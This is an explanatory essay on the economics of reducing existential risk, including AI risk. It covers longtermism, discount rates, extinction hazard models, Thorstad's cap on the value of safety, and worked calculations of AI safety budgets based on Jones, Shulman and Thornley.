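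The objection concerns what governments can do and does not prove that longtermism is false. Thornley has defended longtermism, with Greaves and MacAskill, in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*. Public support is an imperfect test of whose interests matter, because future people can't vote. But a policy that needs decades of steady funding won't protect future people if the next election ends it.

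### How longtermists reply

One reply is that the best long-term policy may be cheap, because the most useful projects would soon run out. Greaves and Tarsney (2023) point out in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard argument applies only to the next dollar spent. That argument is compatible with the view that the world should spend less than 2% of its output on the main technological risks, and that the rest would do more good elsewhere.

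They illustrate this with a simple model in which each doubling of spending adds the same benefit. The world now spends about 0.001% of its output on reducing existential risk. If an extra dollar spent this way does 10 times as much good as a dollar given to the world's poorest people, the best level of spending is about 0.25% of output. If it does 10,000 times as much good, the best level is about 71%, which would leave each person roughly $3,600 a year to live on.

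The reply therefore works only for longtermists who hold fairly modest estimates. Even Greaves and MacAskill's lowest population figure makes AI safety 4,000 times as effective as bednets. If bednets and cash for the poorest do equal good per dollar, the same model implies spending half of world output on AI safety. Greaves and Tarsney say the evidence for this model of returns is far from conclusive, and the share would be lower if returns fall faster. But showing that the overshoot disappears would require an estimate of how quickly the returns to safety spending fall.

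Greaves and Tarsney also argue that much of what helps the far future helps people now. Once the most direct safety work is done, the best way to reduce risk further might be to have competent governments and a prosperous, well-educated population. A society that gave up medicine and leisure to work on safety would probably suffer burnout and political backlash. The psychology is plausible, but the argument makes the best long-term policy depend on how much sacrifice people will tolerate, which is close to Shulman and Thornley's point.

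Longtermists distinguish what would be best from what morality requires. Most people who think it would be best to give nearly everything to the global poor don't think anyone is obliged to do so, though they may still accept a duty to give something. Greaves and MacAskill add that even if there is a limit to how much people can be required to sacrifice, rich societies are far below it. This answers the objection that longtermism is too demanding, but a finance ministry can't use it to decide how much to spend.

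### What longtermism adds to cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley would use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to set most of the budget. They argue that this would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a fully longtermist policy, because the most effective measures already pass a cost-benefit test and further measures would partly duplicate them.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak then becomes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1%. A safer-research programme that halves the first chance cuts the total risk by half a percentage point. An early-warning system that halves the second chance cuts it by the same amount if there is no research programme. If the programme is already in place, the warning system removes only another quarter of a point.

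The example shows why returns can diminish, but the remaining gap might not be small by longtermist standards. With 100 trillion future people, a remaining risk of 0.001 percentage points still represents a billion expected lives.

Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermism mainly adds money for projects that do little for people now alive, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild after a catastrophe. They would base this funding on citizens' altruistic willingness to pay, meaning what people would give to uphold their moral commitments. If Americans would contribute an average of $5 each a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year. The US Department of Justice set some precedent for this when, in analyzing a rule on disabled access, it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do.

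Under this arrangement, longtermists can try to persuade the public to care more about the future, and the budget grows if they succeed. Shulman and Thornley ask them not to lobby for anything beyond that, even in private, so that other citizens can trust the arrangement. The analysis counts partial concern for descendants as a preference of living people. The drawback is that the interests of future generations count only as much as living people want them to.

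### What each position implies for the horizon

The next table applies all four positions to Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion of safety spending. It assumes the catastrophe would be extinction and would come while nearly all of today's people are alive. The third row uses the fading concern described earlier, in which each generation counts half as much as the one before.

| Who counts | People counted | Horizon | Cost per expected life saved |
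|---|---|---|---|
| Present US citizens | 330 million | About 80 years | $300,000 |
| All existing people | 8 billion | About 80 years | $12,500 |
| Existing people, with fading concern for descendants | Equivalent to 11 billion | About 200 years | $9,100 |
| Everyone who might live | 100 trillion or more | A million years or more | $1 or less |

Every figure in the last column is far below $11.8 million, so the spending passes a US government test even if only present citizens count. Only the impersonal view makes it more cost-effective than bednets. Whose lives count therefore matters little to whether a government should spend the first billion, but it matters a lot to how much more the government should spend and to what a charity should fund.

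The 80-year horizons also depend on people living about as long as they do now. Bostrom considers a future in which AI-developed medicine raises remaining life expectancy to about 1,400 years. In that case, even an analysis that counts only people now alive would need a horizon of many centuries.

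## Handling the chance of extinction

An analyst who gives every future life equal weight still has one reason to discount future benefits, because humanity may die out before they arrive. Suppose humanity faces a constant hazard rate *h*, meaning a fixed yearly chance of dying out. The chance that people are still alive after *t* years is e^(−ht), and multiplying a benefit in year *t* by that chance is the same as discounting it at the rate *h*. A life in 2300 is discounted only because it may never happen.

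### What the UK's 1% stands for

Stern's allowance of 0.1% a year implies about a 10% chance of extinction within a century. The UK's 3.5% discount rate included 1% for what HM Treasury calls catastrophic risk, ten times Stern's figure. If that 1% were the yearly chance of extinction, the chance of extinction within a century would be 63%. Humanity would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting another thousand years, compared with 37% at Stern's rate.

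The UK's 1% term has always covered more than extinction. Freeman and Groom traced it to the 2003 Green Book, which described an event so devastating that it wipes out or radically alters a policy's returns. The examples included new technology that makes a project obsolete, natural disasters and major wars. Of the four studies behind the figure, three used people's ordinary risk of dying, which one of them put at 1.18% for 1975, and only the fourth concerned the end of humanity. By 2018 the definition also covered a small premium for projects that pay off most when incomes are high, but the figure was still 1%.

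These risks need different treatment. The chance that a new technology makes a railway obsolete should lower the forecast benefits of that railway, not the value of every public project. Ordinary deaths don't justify discounting a hospital's benefits in 2070, because the hospital will treat whoever is alive then. Extinction and survivable disasters push the discount rate in opposite directions. HM Treasury reasons that a high catastrophic-risk term means society should consume more now. That makes sense if nobody survives, but if people survive in poverty, society should save more for them.

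The 2026 review kept the 1% but gave it what Freeman and Groom call "a very different conceptual justification". It is now a premium for projects whose benefits are largest in good times. Their welfare model supports a premium of about 0.5% and market evidence suggests 1.9%, so 1% is a compromise. They also checked it against survey answers and other countries' practice. On this reading, the discount rate contains no allowance for extinction, so an analyst can include extinction in the forecast benefits without counting it twice.

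The new justification also undermines the old health discount rate of 1.5%, which included the same 1%. If that 1% is a premium for benefits that rise and fall with incomes, there is no obvious reason to apply it to years of life. Without it, only the 0.5% for pure time preference remains, and an endless constant flow of life is worth 200 years of that flow instead of 67.

### When the policy changes the risk

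An analyst evaluating a railway can take the chance of extinction as given when choosing a discount rate. But a policy to prevent extinction changes that chance, so the right discount rate depends on whether the government adopts the policy.

Suppose a policy permanently cuts the yearly chance of extinction from 0.2% to 0.1%. Suppose also that each year of human survival has the same value and that there is no other reason to discount. The next table shows the value of the future, in years of human survival, under three methods.

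| Where the analyst puts the risk | Without the policy | With the policy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the forecast benefits only, with each future's own risk | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| In a fixed discount rate of 0.2% only | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| In both | 250 | 333 | 83 |

The first method is correct. The second shows no benefit because it discounts both futures as if the policy had failed. The third counts the risk twice and gives only a sixth of the true gain. As with social insurance, the analyst should adjust either the discount rate or the benefits, but not both. If a policy changes the risk itself, the analyst should adjust the benefits and base the discount rate only on the other reasons for discounting.

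Treating extinction as a yearly chance also makes the result less sensitive to the discount rate than assuming a fixed date. *Sacrifice, discounting and climate policy* (Karp, 2009) compares a permanent loss that is certain to begin in 200 years with one that could begin at any time but takes 200 years on average. To avoid the first, people should be willing to give up 13.5% of the threatened amount every year from now on if their time preference is 1%, but only 0.25% if it is 3%. For the second, the figures are 33% at 1% and 14% at 3%, because the loss might begin as soon as next year and discounting barely reduces the weight of a loss that starts that early.

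### Does a greater danger make people less willing to prevent it?

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that acknowledging the risk of extinction makes people more impatient and so less willing to invest in avoiding it. The model separates a person's own yearly chance of dying, *m*, from the yearly chance of human extinction, *M*. For someone who cares only about their own consumption, the two are equivalent, and the discount rate is roughly *m* + *M*.

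For people who care fully about their descendants, the risk of individual death, *m*, drops out of the discount rate if births replace deaths, because later family members enjoy the benefits. The risk of extinction, *M*, remains because having children can't protect a family against it. Suppose *m* is 1% and people raise their estimate of *M* from 0.1% to 1%. A selfish person's discount rate rises from 1.1% to 2%, while the rate of a family that cares fully about its descendants rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. A change in the estimated risk of extinction therefore has the largest proportional effect on the discount rates of the most patient people.

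This effect depends on uncertainty about the date of extinction. Growiec and Prettner show that if everyone knew exactly when humanity would die out, extinction would not affect the discount rate for earlier years. The calculation would stop at that date, as in a truncated analysis.

They accept one exception to their paradox, which is when people believe that a measure will successfully lower the risk. That covers most of the policies an AI safety budget would pay for, so it matters how large the exception is. Karp's formula gives the share of their welfare that people should be willing to give up permanently to remove a hazard *h*, when time preference is *ρ*. The share is *h*/(*h* + *ρ*). More generally, for a permanent cut of size *Δ* it is *Δ*/(*h* + *ρ*). At a time preference of 1%, the results are:

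| Yearly chance of extinction | To remove the risk | To halve it | To cut it by 0.1 percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 4.5% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| 5% | 83% | 42% | 1.7% |

A greater danger makes people more willing to pay for measures that remove a given share of it, but less willing to pay for those that remove a fixed amount. The paradox therefore holds for a programme that closes only one of many routes to disaster. It also holds for slow programmes, since a 5% yearly risk means a 39% chance of extinction before a ten-year research project has any effect. Growiec and Prettner derive their result from theory and do not test whether people who worry about extinction save or invest less.

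### Thorstad's cap on the value of safety

*High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023) reaches a related result without relying on impatience. It challenges the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable because the future could be very long. Many people who make this claim also think the present risk is very high. Toby Ord put it at one in six by 2100, and participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction alone. Thorstad argues that high risk usually weakens the case for astronomical value.

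Let *v* be the value of a century of human life and *r* the chance of extinction in each century, both constant. A century's value counts only if humanity survives it. The expected value of the future is then

v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century this is worth four centuries, and at 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. If humanity does survive, it gains this century's value plus the expected value of everything after it, or

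v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r.

The policy's gain is therefore

fr × v/r = fv.

The policy's gain does not depend on the level of risk, because a higher risk gives the policy more to prevent but shortens the future it saves by the same proportion. With *r* at 20% and *f* at 10%, the gain is 0.1*v*, or ten years' worth of human life. Even eliminating this century's risk would gain only one century's worth.

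If a policy cuts the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is high. A one-point cut is worth 0.05*v* when the risk is 20% and 0.5*v* when it is 2%. Making a policy's effect permanent also helps less than one might expect. *High risk, low reward* shows that cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century gains only five-ninths of *v* when the risk is 20%.

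The gain is larger if the value of each century grows over time. If the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, the hundredth a hundred times as much, and so on, the same 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5*v*. If value grows with the square of time, the cut is worth 4.5*v* at a 20% risk and 495*v* at 2%. A commenter in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an online discussion of Thorstad's argument, objected that even this growth may be too slow, since a civilisation that used most of the Sun's energy might produce a billion times as much value per century as ours. Thorstad replied that the conclusion might hold under even faster growth than the paper considers, but he had not examined the commenter's proposal that value might rise rapidly to a very high plateau. If humanity reached that plateau soon, the gain would be far larger.

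Thorstad's cap is a problem for claims of astronomical value, but it leaves the ordinary case for safety spending mostly intact. With 8 billion people, 0.1*v* is 80 billion years of life. If the risk is 20% per century and the catastrophe is extinction, Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package, which cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, gains 0.005*v*, or 4 billion years of life at $100 each. That cost per year of life is about the same as for the reliable health programme in Tarsney's comparison, and far below the roughly $300,000 implied by US government practice.

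### If the danger is temporary

The cap depends on the risk staying high. Carl Sagan and others have suggested that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", in which it has the technology to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control it. Suppose the risk is *r* this century and falls to a much lower *r′* in every later century. If humanity survives this century, the future is worth

v + v(1 − r′)/r′ = v/r′.

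Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* still raises the chance of survival by *fr*, so the gain is now

f·r·v/r′.

With *r* at 20%, *f* at 10% and *r′* at 0.1%, the gain is 0.02 × 1,000*v*, or 20*v*, which is 200 times the gain under constant risk. In this case, a higher present risk makes the policy more valuable.

The gain shrinks if the dangerous period lasts longer, because humanity has to survive more centuries of danger before it is safe. The next table uses the same cut in this century's risk.

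| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2*v* | 20*v* | 200*v* |
| 5 centuries | 0.9*v* | 8*v* | 82*v* |
| 10 centuries | 0.4*v* | 3*v* | 27*v* |
| 20 centuries | 0.1*v* | 0.4*v* | 3*v* |

The risk could also change in more complicated ways, and Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* adds these to the same kind of model.

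This disagreement hardly matters for an analyst with a short evaluation horizon. The next table compares constant risk with risk that lasts one century.

| Years counted | Gain if risk stays at 20% | Gain if risk falls to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02*v* | 0.02*v* |
| 1,000 | 0.09*v* | 0.2*v* |
| 10,000 | 0.1*v* | 1.9*v* |
| No limit | 0.1*v* | 20*v* |

Most governments can ignore the question of how to handle the chance of extinction, because they count effects over only a century or so. The question matters to longtermists because, when a danger is temporary, 99% of the gain from reducing it comes after the first thousand years.

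### How likely is a safer future?

History gives some support to the idea that high risk is unusual. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. Its chance of surviving that long would have been 5% at a risk of 0.1% per century, and essentially zero at 20%, so the past risk was probably lower than 0.1%. A later risk of 0.1% per century would therefore not require the future to be safer than the past.

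But this record is weak evidence about technologies that didn't exist for most of it. One commenter in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* argued that if risk was low and is now high, a return to low risk is no more surprising than permanently high risk. Another replied that risk could also keep rising, fluctuate over long periods or drift at random, and that several of these patterns make continued danger more likely. Both accepted that answering the question seriously requires looking at the technologies themselves.

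The most specific argument for later safety is economic. As people get richer, they can spend more on protecting themselves. In a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, research on safety technologies reduces the risk exponentially. Thorstad replied that the risk must also fall fast enough, and that Aschenbrenner's model assumes this speed without explaining it. New dangers could appear as quickly as old ones come under control. Settling other planets might help, since some groups would eventually be too far apart for one disaster to reach them all, but this is unlikely within the next century.

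AI is another reason to expect the danger to be temporary. The transition to systems more capable than people may happen only once, and if it goes well, those systems could help control other threats. However, *r′* has to include every later cause of extinction. Suppose AI accounts for half of a 20% risk and becomes safe after this century, while the other half remains. Then *r′* is 10%, and the gain from the same policy is only 0.2*v*. For the gain to approach 20*v*, advanced AI would also have to make engineered pandemics and other dangers much less likely.

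Thorstad considers the evidence for a temporary danger weak, but even a small probability that the danger is temporary raises the expected gain considerably. If there is a 1% chance of the 20*v* case and a 99% chance of constant risk, the average gain is 0.3*v*, three times Thorstad's 0.1*v*. At a 10% chance it is about 2.1*v*. As with Weitzman's uncertain discount rates, the case with the lowest long-run rate dominates the average. An analyst must therefore be almost certain that the danger will last to keep the value close to 0.1*v*, and the evidence doesn't justify that much confidence either.

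### Weitzman's catastrophic tails

Weitzman made a different argument about catastrophe, which he called the dismal theorem. It concerns how much people should pay now to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in a future that might be disastrously poor. With an elasticity of 2, a dollar does 10,000 times as much good for someone whose consumption has fallen to a hundredth of today's, and a million times as much if it has fallen to a thousandth. If the probabilities of these outcomes shrink more slowly than the value of a dollar rises, the expected value of the extra unit is infinite. Weitzman derived this "fat-tailed" distribution from uncertainty about how widely outcomes vary, since a few past observations can't rule out very large variations.

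Some economists concluded that catastrophic risk makes the discount rate a secondary issue, because discounting an infinite value by any fixed percentage leaves it infinite. A weaker and less controversial conclusion is that uncertainty about the odds of disaster should make people considerably more willing to provide for the future.

Critics have questioned whether climate change could reduce consumption so close to zero. Karp stresses a more basic objection from Horowitz and Lange, that the infinite value applies only to the first tiny amount that people set aside. Once future people have something to live on, further amounts are worth much less to them. In Weitzman's two-period setting, people with no time preference should never transfer more than half of what they have.

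Karp illustrates this with an example in which people a century from now will either be as rich as today or have nothing except what the present generation sets aside. The elasticity is 2. Solving Karp's equation gives the share of present consumption that people should set aside:

| Chance of having nothing | Time preference 1% | Time preference 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 5% |
| 10% | 17% | 7% |
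| 20% | 22% | 9% |

In every row, the first unit set aside has infinite expected value, but the best amount to set aside is finite and still depends on the discount rate. Raising time preference from 1% to 3% cuts that amount by more than half, while doubling the chance of disaster raises it by about a third. Nordhaus rejected Weitzman's stronger claim about cost-benefit analysis but agreed that discounting is secondary when the outlook is catastrophic. Karp replies that Nordhaus reported no catastrophic model runs to support this. In the runs Nordhaus did report, which assumed ordinary damages, lowering time preference from 1.5% to 0.1% raised the best carbon tax from $42 to $102 per tonne of carbon.

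Weitzman's argument fits AI even less well than climate change. Like the case for social insurance, it depends on some people surviving. It might apply to a disaster that leaves survivors in extreme poverty, for whom stored food or a refuge would be extremely valuable. But it also assumes that the present generation can be sure of getting those supplies to them, which is doubtful if AI systems have taken control of the world's resources.

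## Worked example: spending on safety research

A large safety budget can look worthwhile even to an analyst who ignores distant generations, because people alive today would lose so much in an AI catastrophe. Jones makes this case in the most detail. He takes the development of AI as given and models what share of society's income should be spent on making AI safer.

### How Jones's model works

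Society divides its income between consumption and safety for *T* years. Humanity then either dies out or escapes the danger for good. In the baseline case, *T* is 10 and the chance of extinction without safety spending is *p* = 1%, well below the medians of 5% and 10% in the survey of AI researchers.

Money can remove only part of the risk. If society spends a share *s* of its income each year, the remaining chance of extinction is

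p(1 − a) + pa(1 − k)^(Ts).

Here *a* is the part of the risk that spending could ever remove, and *k* is the fraction of that part that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. Jones sets both at one half. In slides dated August 2025, Jones notes that spending a year's GDP would then lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Spending a second year's GDP would lower it only to 0.625%.

The benefit is the life that people would otherwise lose. Jones values this at 180 years of average consumption today for a 40-year-old. Ten years of ageing and discounting reduce that value to *L* = 122.

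Society should raise *s* until one more dollar does as much good in safety research as in people's pockets. Jones assumes an elasticity of 2, so people who give up a share *s* of their income value another dollar 1/(1 − s)² times as much as before. The best share then solves

(1 − k)^(−Ts) = B(1 − s)², where B = −T ln(1 − k) × paL.

*B* compares the benefit of the first dollar of spending with its cost, so the best share is zero whenever *B* is below 1. At baseline *B* is 6.93 × 0.005 × 122, or 4.2, and the equation holds at *s* = 15.8%. Spending that much for ten years would lower the risk to 0.67%. Jones also changes the assumptions one at a time:

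| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk falls due in 5 years | 16.9% |
| Risk falls due in 20 years | 10.2% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Life worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

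The future generation in the last row is as large as the present population, and Jones values each of its lives at twice the value of a 40-year-old's, because a newborn has about twice as long to live.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew the uncertain inputs at random. The initial risk varied between 0% and 2%, the share of it that spending could remove between 0% and 100%, and the value of a life between $5 million and $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33% of the runs, mostly those that combined a low risk with ineffective spending. When Jones let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

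### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

These shares are too high, because the formula compares the benefit of ten years of spending with the cost of only one. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs 1.58 years of income. It removes a third of a percentage point of risk, which is worth 0.41 years of income if a life is worth 122 years of income. Even removing the full half a percentage point that spending can remove would be worth only 0.61 years of income.

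The error arises because Jones measures the value of life in years of income but treats *s* as a share of income over a ten-year period. Counting all ten years of cost divides *B* by ten. At baseline, *B* falls from 4.2 to 0.42, and the best share is zero. If the initial risk is 5%, *B* is 2.1 and the best share is 8.3%. If the initial risk is 10%, the best share is 15.8%, the figure Jones reports for a 1% risk. By a rough calculation, more than four in five of the original simulations would also give zero.

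Safety is still worth a lot in Jones's model, but how much to spend on it depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. The baseline combines a fairly small risk with very ineffective spending, since the United States would have to give up about $30 trillion to cut the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. If a programme could eliminate all of the half-point that is removable, people should be willing to pay nearly 6% of their income for it every year for ten years.

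### Ending the count early

Jones's model has no endpoint beyond the length of a life. The calculation here, which is not in the paper, keeps Jones's formula and baseline but counts only the years people would live before a chosen endpoint.

It assumes that every remaining year of life has the same value. Jones's 180 years of consumption cover 40 years of life, so each year of life is worth 4.5 years of consumption. The risk falls due in year 10, and an analysis that ends *n* years later counts *n* years of life per person, up to the full 30. With Jones's discounting for the ten-year wait, *L* is 4.5 × 0.904 × *n*, or about 4.07*n*. Then

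B = 6.93 × 0.005 × 4.07n = 0.141n.

*B* reaches 1 when *n* is about 7.1. An analysis that ends before roughly year 17 therefore supports no safety spending at all. (Jones also gives a rounded version of the condition, which would move this to year 20.) After that, the best share rises quickly:

| Last year counted | Years of life counted | Best share under Jones's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 7 | 0% |
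| 20 | 10 | 3.8% |
| 25 | 15 | 8.3% |
| 30 | 20 | 11.5% |
| 40 | 30 | 15.8% |

The next table gives the endpoint at which spending becomes worthwhile for different levels of risk, first under Jones's formula and then with all ten years of cost included.

| Initial chance of extinction | Jones's formula | All ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Year 24 | Never |
| 1% | Year 17 | Never |
| 2% | Year 14 | Never |
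| 5% | Year 11 | Year 24 |
| 10% | Year 11 | Year 17 |

"Never" means that even all 30 remaining years of life are not worth the cost. In those rows, the endpoint makes no difference unless the analyst also counts people not yet born. At a 1% risk, counting one future generation, as Jones does, raises the best share from zero to about 5%.

The early endpoint matters only if the analyst counts each year of life in the year it is lived. An analysis that stops in year 10 but values each death at the full value of a statistical life gives the same result as one that stops in year 40. Two agencies that both report a "ten-year horizon" could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same programme.

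### Shulman and Thornley's package

Shulman and Thornley avoid Jones's problem with units by comparing total costs with total benefits. Their main result uses deliberately cautious inputs, but they also report one using inputs they consider more reasonable.

| | Cautious inputs | More reasonable inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Cost over ten years | $400 billion | $400 billion |
| Cut in the risk of global catastrophe | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
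| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Present value of benefits to Americans | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Benefits divided by costs | 1.6 | 20 |

Most of the difference comes from the assumed cut in risk, which multiplies the benefit by five. The higher value of life adds about 70%, and the lower discount rate adds less than 50%.

By Shulman and Thornley's figures, Americans have about 44 years of life left on average. If their remaining lifespans are spread evenly between 0 and 88 years, and the analyst again counts only life before the endpoint, the package breaks even around year 44 with the cautious inputs and around year 12 with the other inputs. Year 12 is only two years after Shulman and Thornley assume the benefit arrives. An analyst can therefore ignore most of the argument about horizons if they accept a half-point cut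 in risk, but not if they accept only a tenth of a point.

The package as a whole is weak evidence about whether AI research is worth its cost. Shulman and Thornley's itemised costs come to $319.6 billion, which they round up, and nearly all of it pays for protection against pandemics. Work on AI safety and governance accounts for at most $10 billion. A package can pass a cost-benefit test even if some of its parts would fail, so the AI work should be tested separately. To pass on the cautious inputs, $10 billion of AI work would have to lower the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000.

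Shulman and Thornley also expect spending to reduce risk far more than Jones does. In Jones's baseline, $400 billion of American spending would cut the risk by about 0.004 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume 0.1 points even in their cautious case, more than 20 times as much. Their package also covers nuclear war and pandemics, for which governments can buy better-tested measures, but neither figure is based on measured results.

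### Paying every year to remove the risk

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner ask what share of consumption people should give up each year, forever, to be certain of avoiding an AI catastrophe. They compare a world in which safe AI makes people steadily richer with one in which AI brings the same growth but may cause extinction.

Their figure of at least 10% of consumption a year applies to a 1% chance of immediate extinction when AI takes over, followed by a 1% chance of extinction 50 years later. People should give up 12% if growth is 5% and the rate of pure time preference is 5%, or 25% if growth is 30% and the rate is 3%. Both results use an elasticity of 1, and the authors report that higher values would justify giving up almost everything.

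The calculation covers an endless future, but in the 12% case the result hardly depends on distant generations, because the payments continue for as long as the benefits. For the immediate 1% risk alone, people should pay 11.1% with no endpoint and 10.4% if both payments and benefits stop after ten years. In Jones's model, by contrast, society pays for ten years before anyone gains a year of life, so an early endpoint includes the costs but excludes the benefits.

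The result is much more sensitive to the value of life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption relative to a subsistence level at which life has no value. Their published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level, which makes a year of life worth almost 11 years of consumption, compared with 4.5 in Jones's model. Using Jones's figure would cut the 12% to about 6%.

Even 6% is a large share, but it is the most that people should pay for a measure that is certain to work. The calculation does not estimate the best budget, because it leaves out what a dollar of safety research achieves.

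### Why the sums are large without distant generations

All three calculations multiply a modest probability by decades of life for everyone alive. Suppose that, after Jones's adjustments for age and discounting, the remaining life of each of 340 million Americans is worth $6.8 million in ten years' time. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point is then worth $23 trillion. That is most of a year's US GDP, and it excludes people abroad and anyone born later.

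For the same reason, these arguments avoid the excessive spending that Shulman and Thornley find in longtermist ones. Valuing a life at $10 million limits what society should pay, however many people might live in the future. With Jones's figures, $1 billion of American spending has to cut the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 2.3 million to be worthwhile. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for $1 billion of well-chosen AI safety work, a cut of 1 in 100,000, would easily meet that threshold. But they offered it as an assumption, and it is the number that critics doubt most.

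### Would the money work?

Jones does not derive his values for effectiveness from evidence about past safety research. Under his formula, the best share is zero if spending a year's GDP would eliminate less than 15% of the removable risk. Counting all ten years of cost, and with an initial risk of 5%, the threshold is 28%. Nobody has data showing whether the true figure is above or below these thresholds.

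The effect of safety spending might even be negative. A commenter in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, an online discussion of Jones's paper, pointed out that many people who work on AI risk accuse others in the field of making it worse. If a project has a 1 in 4 chance of raising the risk by as much as it was meant to lower it, and otherwise works as intended, its expected effect is half of what its supporters claim.

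The economist Joshua Gans doubts that more spending would reduce the risk much. In *I think we will be ok*, he argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its development dramatically, which society won't do because AI is too valuable. If he is right, the main cost of safety is lost or delayed AI progress, which a research budget doesn't include.

Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who discussed Jones's paper at a conference, raised a similar problem in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* Most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how AI develops, so it is hard to treat safety spending as a separate choice.

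Lashkari also questions whether society should fix its plan in advance, because people will learn about the danger and adopt AI at the same time. A government could start with a smaller programme and expand whatever works. This is a good reason to spend in stages, but a weaker one if the risk is five years away, because the evidence might arrive too late to use. Lashkari adds that people may want extra protection when they distrust the probabilities. That supports a larger budget only if they distrust the estimated size of the risk. Someone who distrusts estimates of how well the research works, and plans for the worst case, would spend less.

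The field can also grow only so fast. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a New York Times column from 2025, cites an estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million in the previous year on reducing existential risk from AI. Jones's 1% of US GDP would be about 3,000 times as much. At $500,000 per researcher, including equipment, even $100 billion a year would pay for 200,000 people. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites an estimate that about 400 people worked on AI alignment in 2022. The field has grown since then, and computing could absorb a lot of money, but a budget this large would soon have to pay for much less promising work.

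In Jones's formula, returns diminish so gradually that the first $100 billion achieves almost as much per dollar as the first $1 million. But if the best projects are few and cheap, the first few billion dollars could be extremely good value and the next hundred billion mostly wasted. Low current spending is therefore a strong argument for spending more, but only a weak argument for spending any particular share of GDP.

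Jones accepts much of this uncertainty. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he said he couldn't give an exact figure but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". In his slides, he said it was straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion a year, which is far less than his model's 15.8%.

### Is each life worth $10 million when everyone is at risk?

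The usual value of a statistical life is estimated from much smaller risks than Jones's 1% risk. People can't pay for large reductions in risk at the same rate as for small ones, because they would run out of money. Jones partly accounts for this by assuming that each further dollar is more painful to give up.

A harder question is whether society treats extinction as the sum of individual deaths. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, tests this with spending on asteroid defence. By a generous estimate, the United States had spent up to about $3 billion, including on a 2022 mission that changed an asteroid's path. Chevalier guesses that these efforts halved the danger, which would reduce the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. That saves about 4,100 American lives in expectation, at roughly $0.75 million each. Jones's equivalent figure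 is $7.5 million. With the lower figure, his formula would give a best share of zero at baseline.

However, what a government spends is poor evidence of what its citizens value. Chevalier notes that most Americans favour asteroid defence, but suggests that they may struggle to judge whether spending on such unlikely events is high enough. Countries can also rely on each other's spending. Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroid defence as the United States, and most other countries spend nothing meaningful. AI safety research has the same problem, because one country's research protects other countries too. Asteroid spending is therefore a better guide to what governments will spend on AI safety research than to what that research is worth.

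### Which inputs matter more than the horizon

The shape of Jones's curve and the units of his formula matter less if the analyst asks how much a given programme has to achieve. Take the $100 billion a year that Jones suggested, for ten years, and value each American year of life at $250,000, which is $10 million divided by 40. Ignoring any discounting of the costs, the programme has to cut the chance of extinction by:

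| Last year counted | Cut needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.26 percentage points |
| 20 | 0.13 |
| 40 | 0.043 |

Moving the endpoint from year 20 to year 40 makes the test three times easier to pass. Estimates of the spending's effectiveness differ by more than that. At the rate Shulman and Thornley assume for their cautious package, $1 trillion would cut the risk by 0.25 points, nearly enough even with an endpoint in year 15. On Jones's baseline curve, it would cut the risk by 0.011 points, too little for any endpoint in the table.

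The size of the risk matters about as much. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists estimates from below 0.01% to above 95%. On Jones's curve, raising the initial risk from 1% to 5% makes the same spending five times as effective, so the $1 trillion programme would pass with an endpoint in year 40 but still fail with one in year 20. The value of life could change the result by a factor of ten if Chevalier's figure is right. The discount rate has a smaller effect because the risk is only ten years away. Raising the rate from 1% to 7% for those ten years lowers the best share under Jones's formula from 15.8% to about 9%.

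The horizon matters most when it ends before the date the risk is expected to materialize, or within a few years after it, because the analysis then includes the full cost of the research but few or none of the years of life it might save. Once the horizon extends two or three decades past that date, better evidence about what safety research achieves would help more in setting the budget than extending the horizon further.

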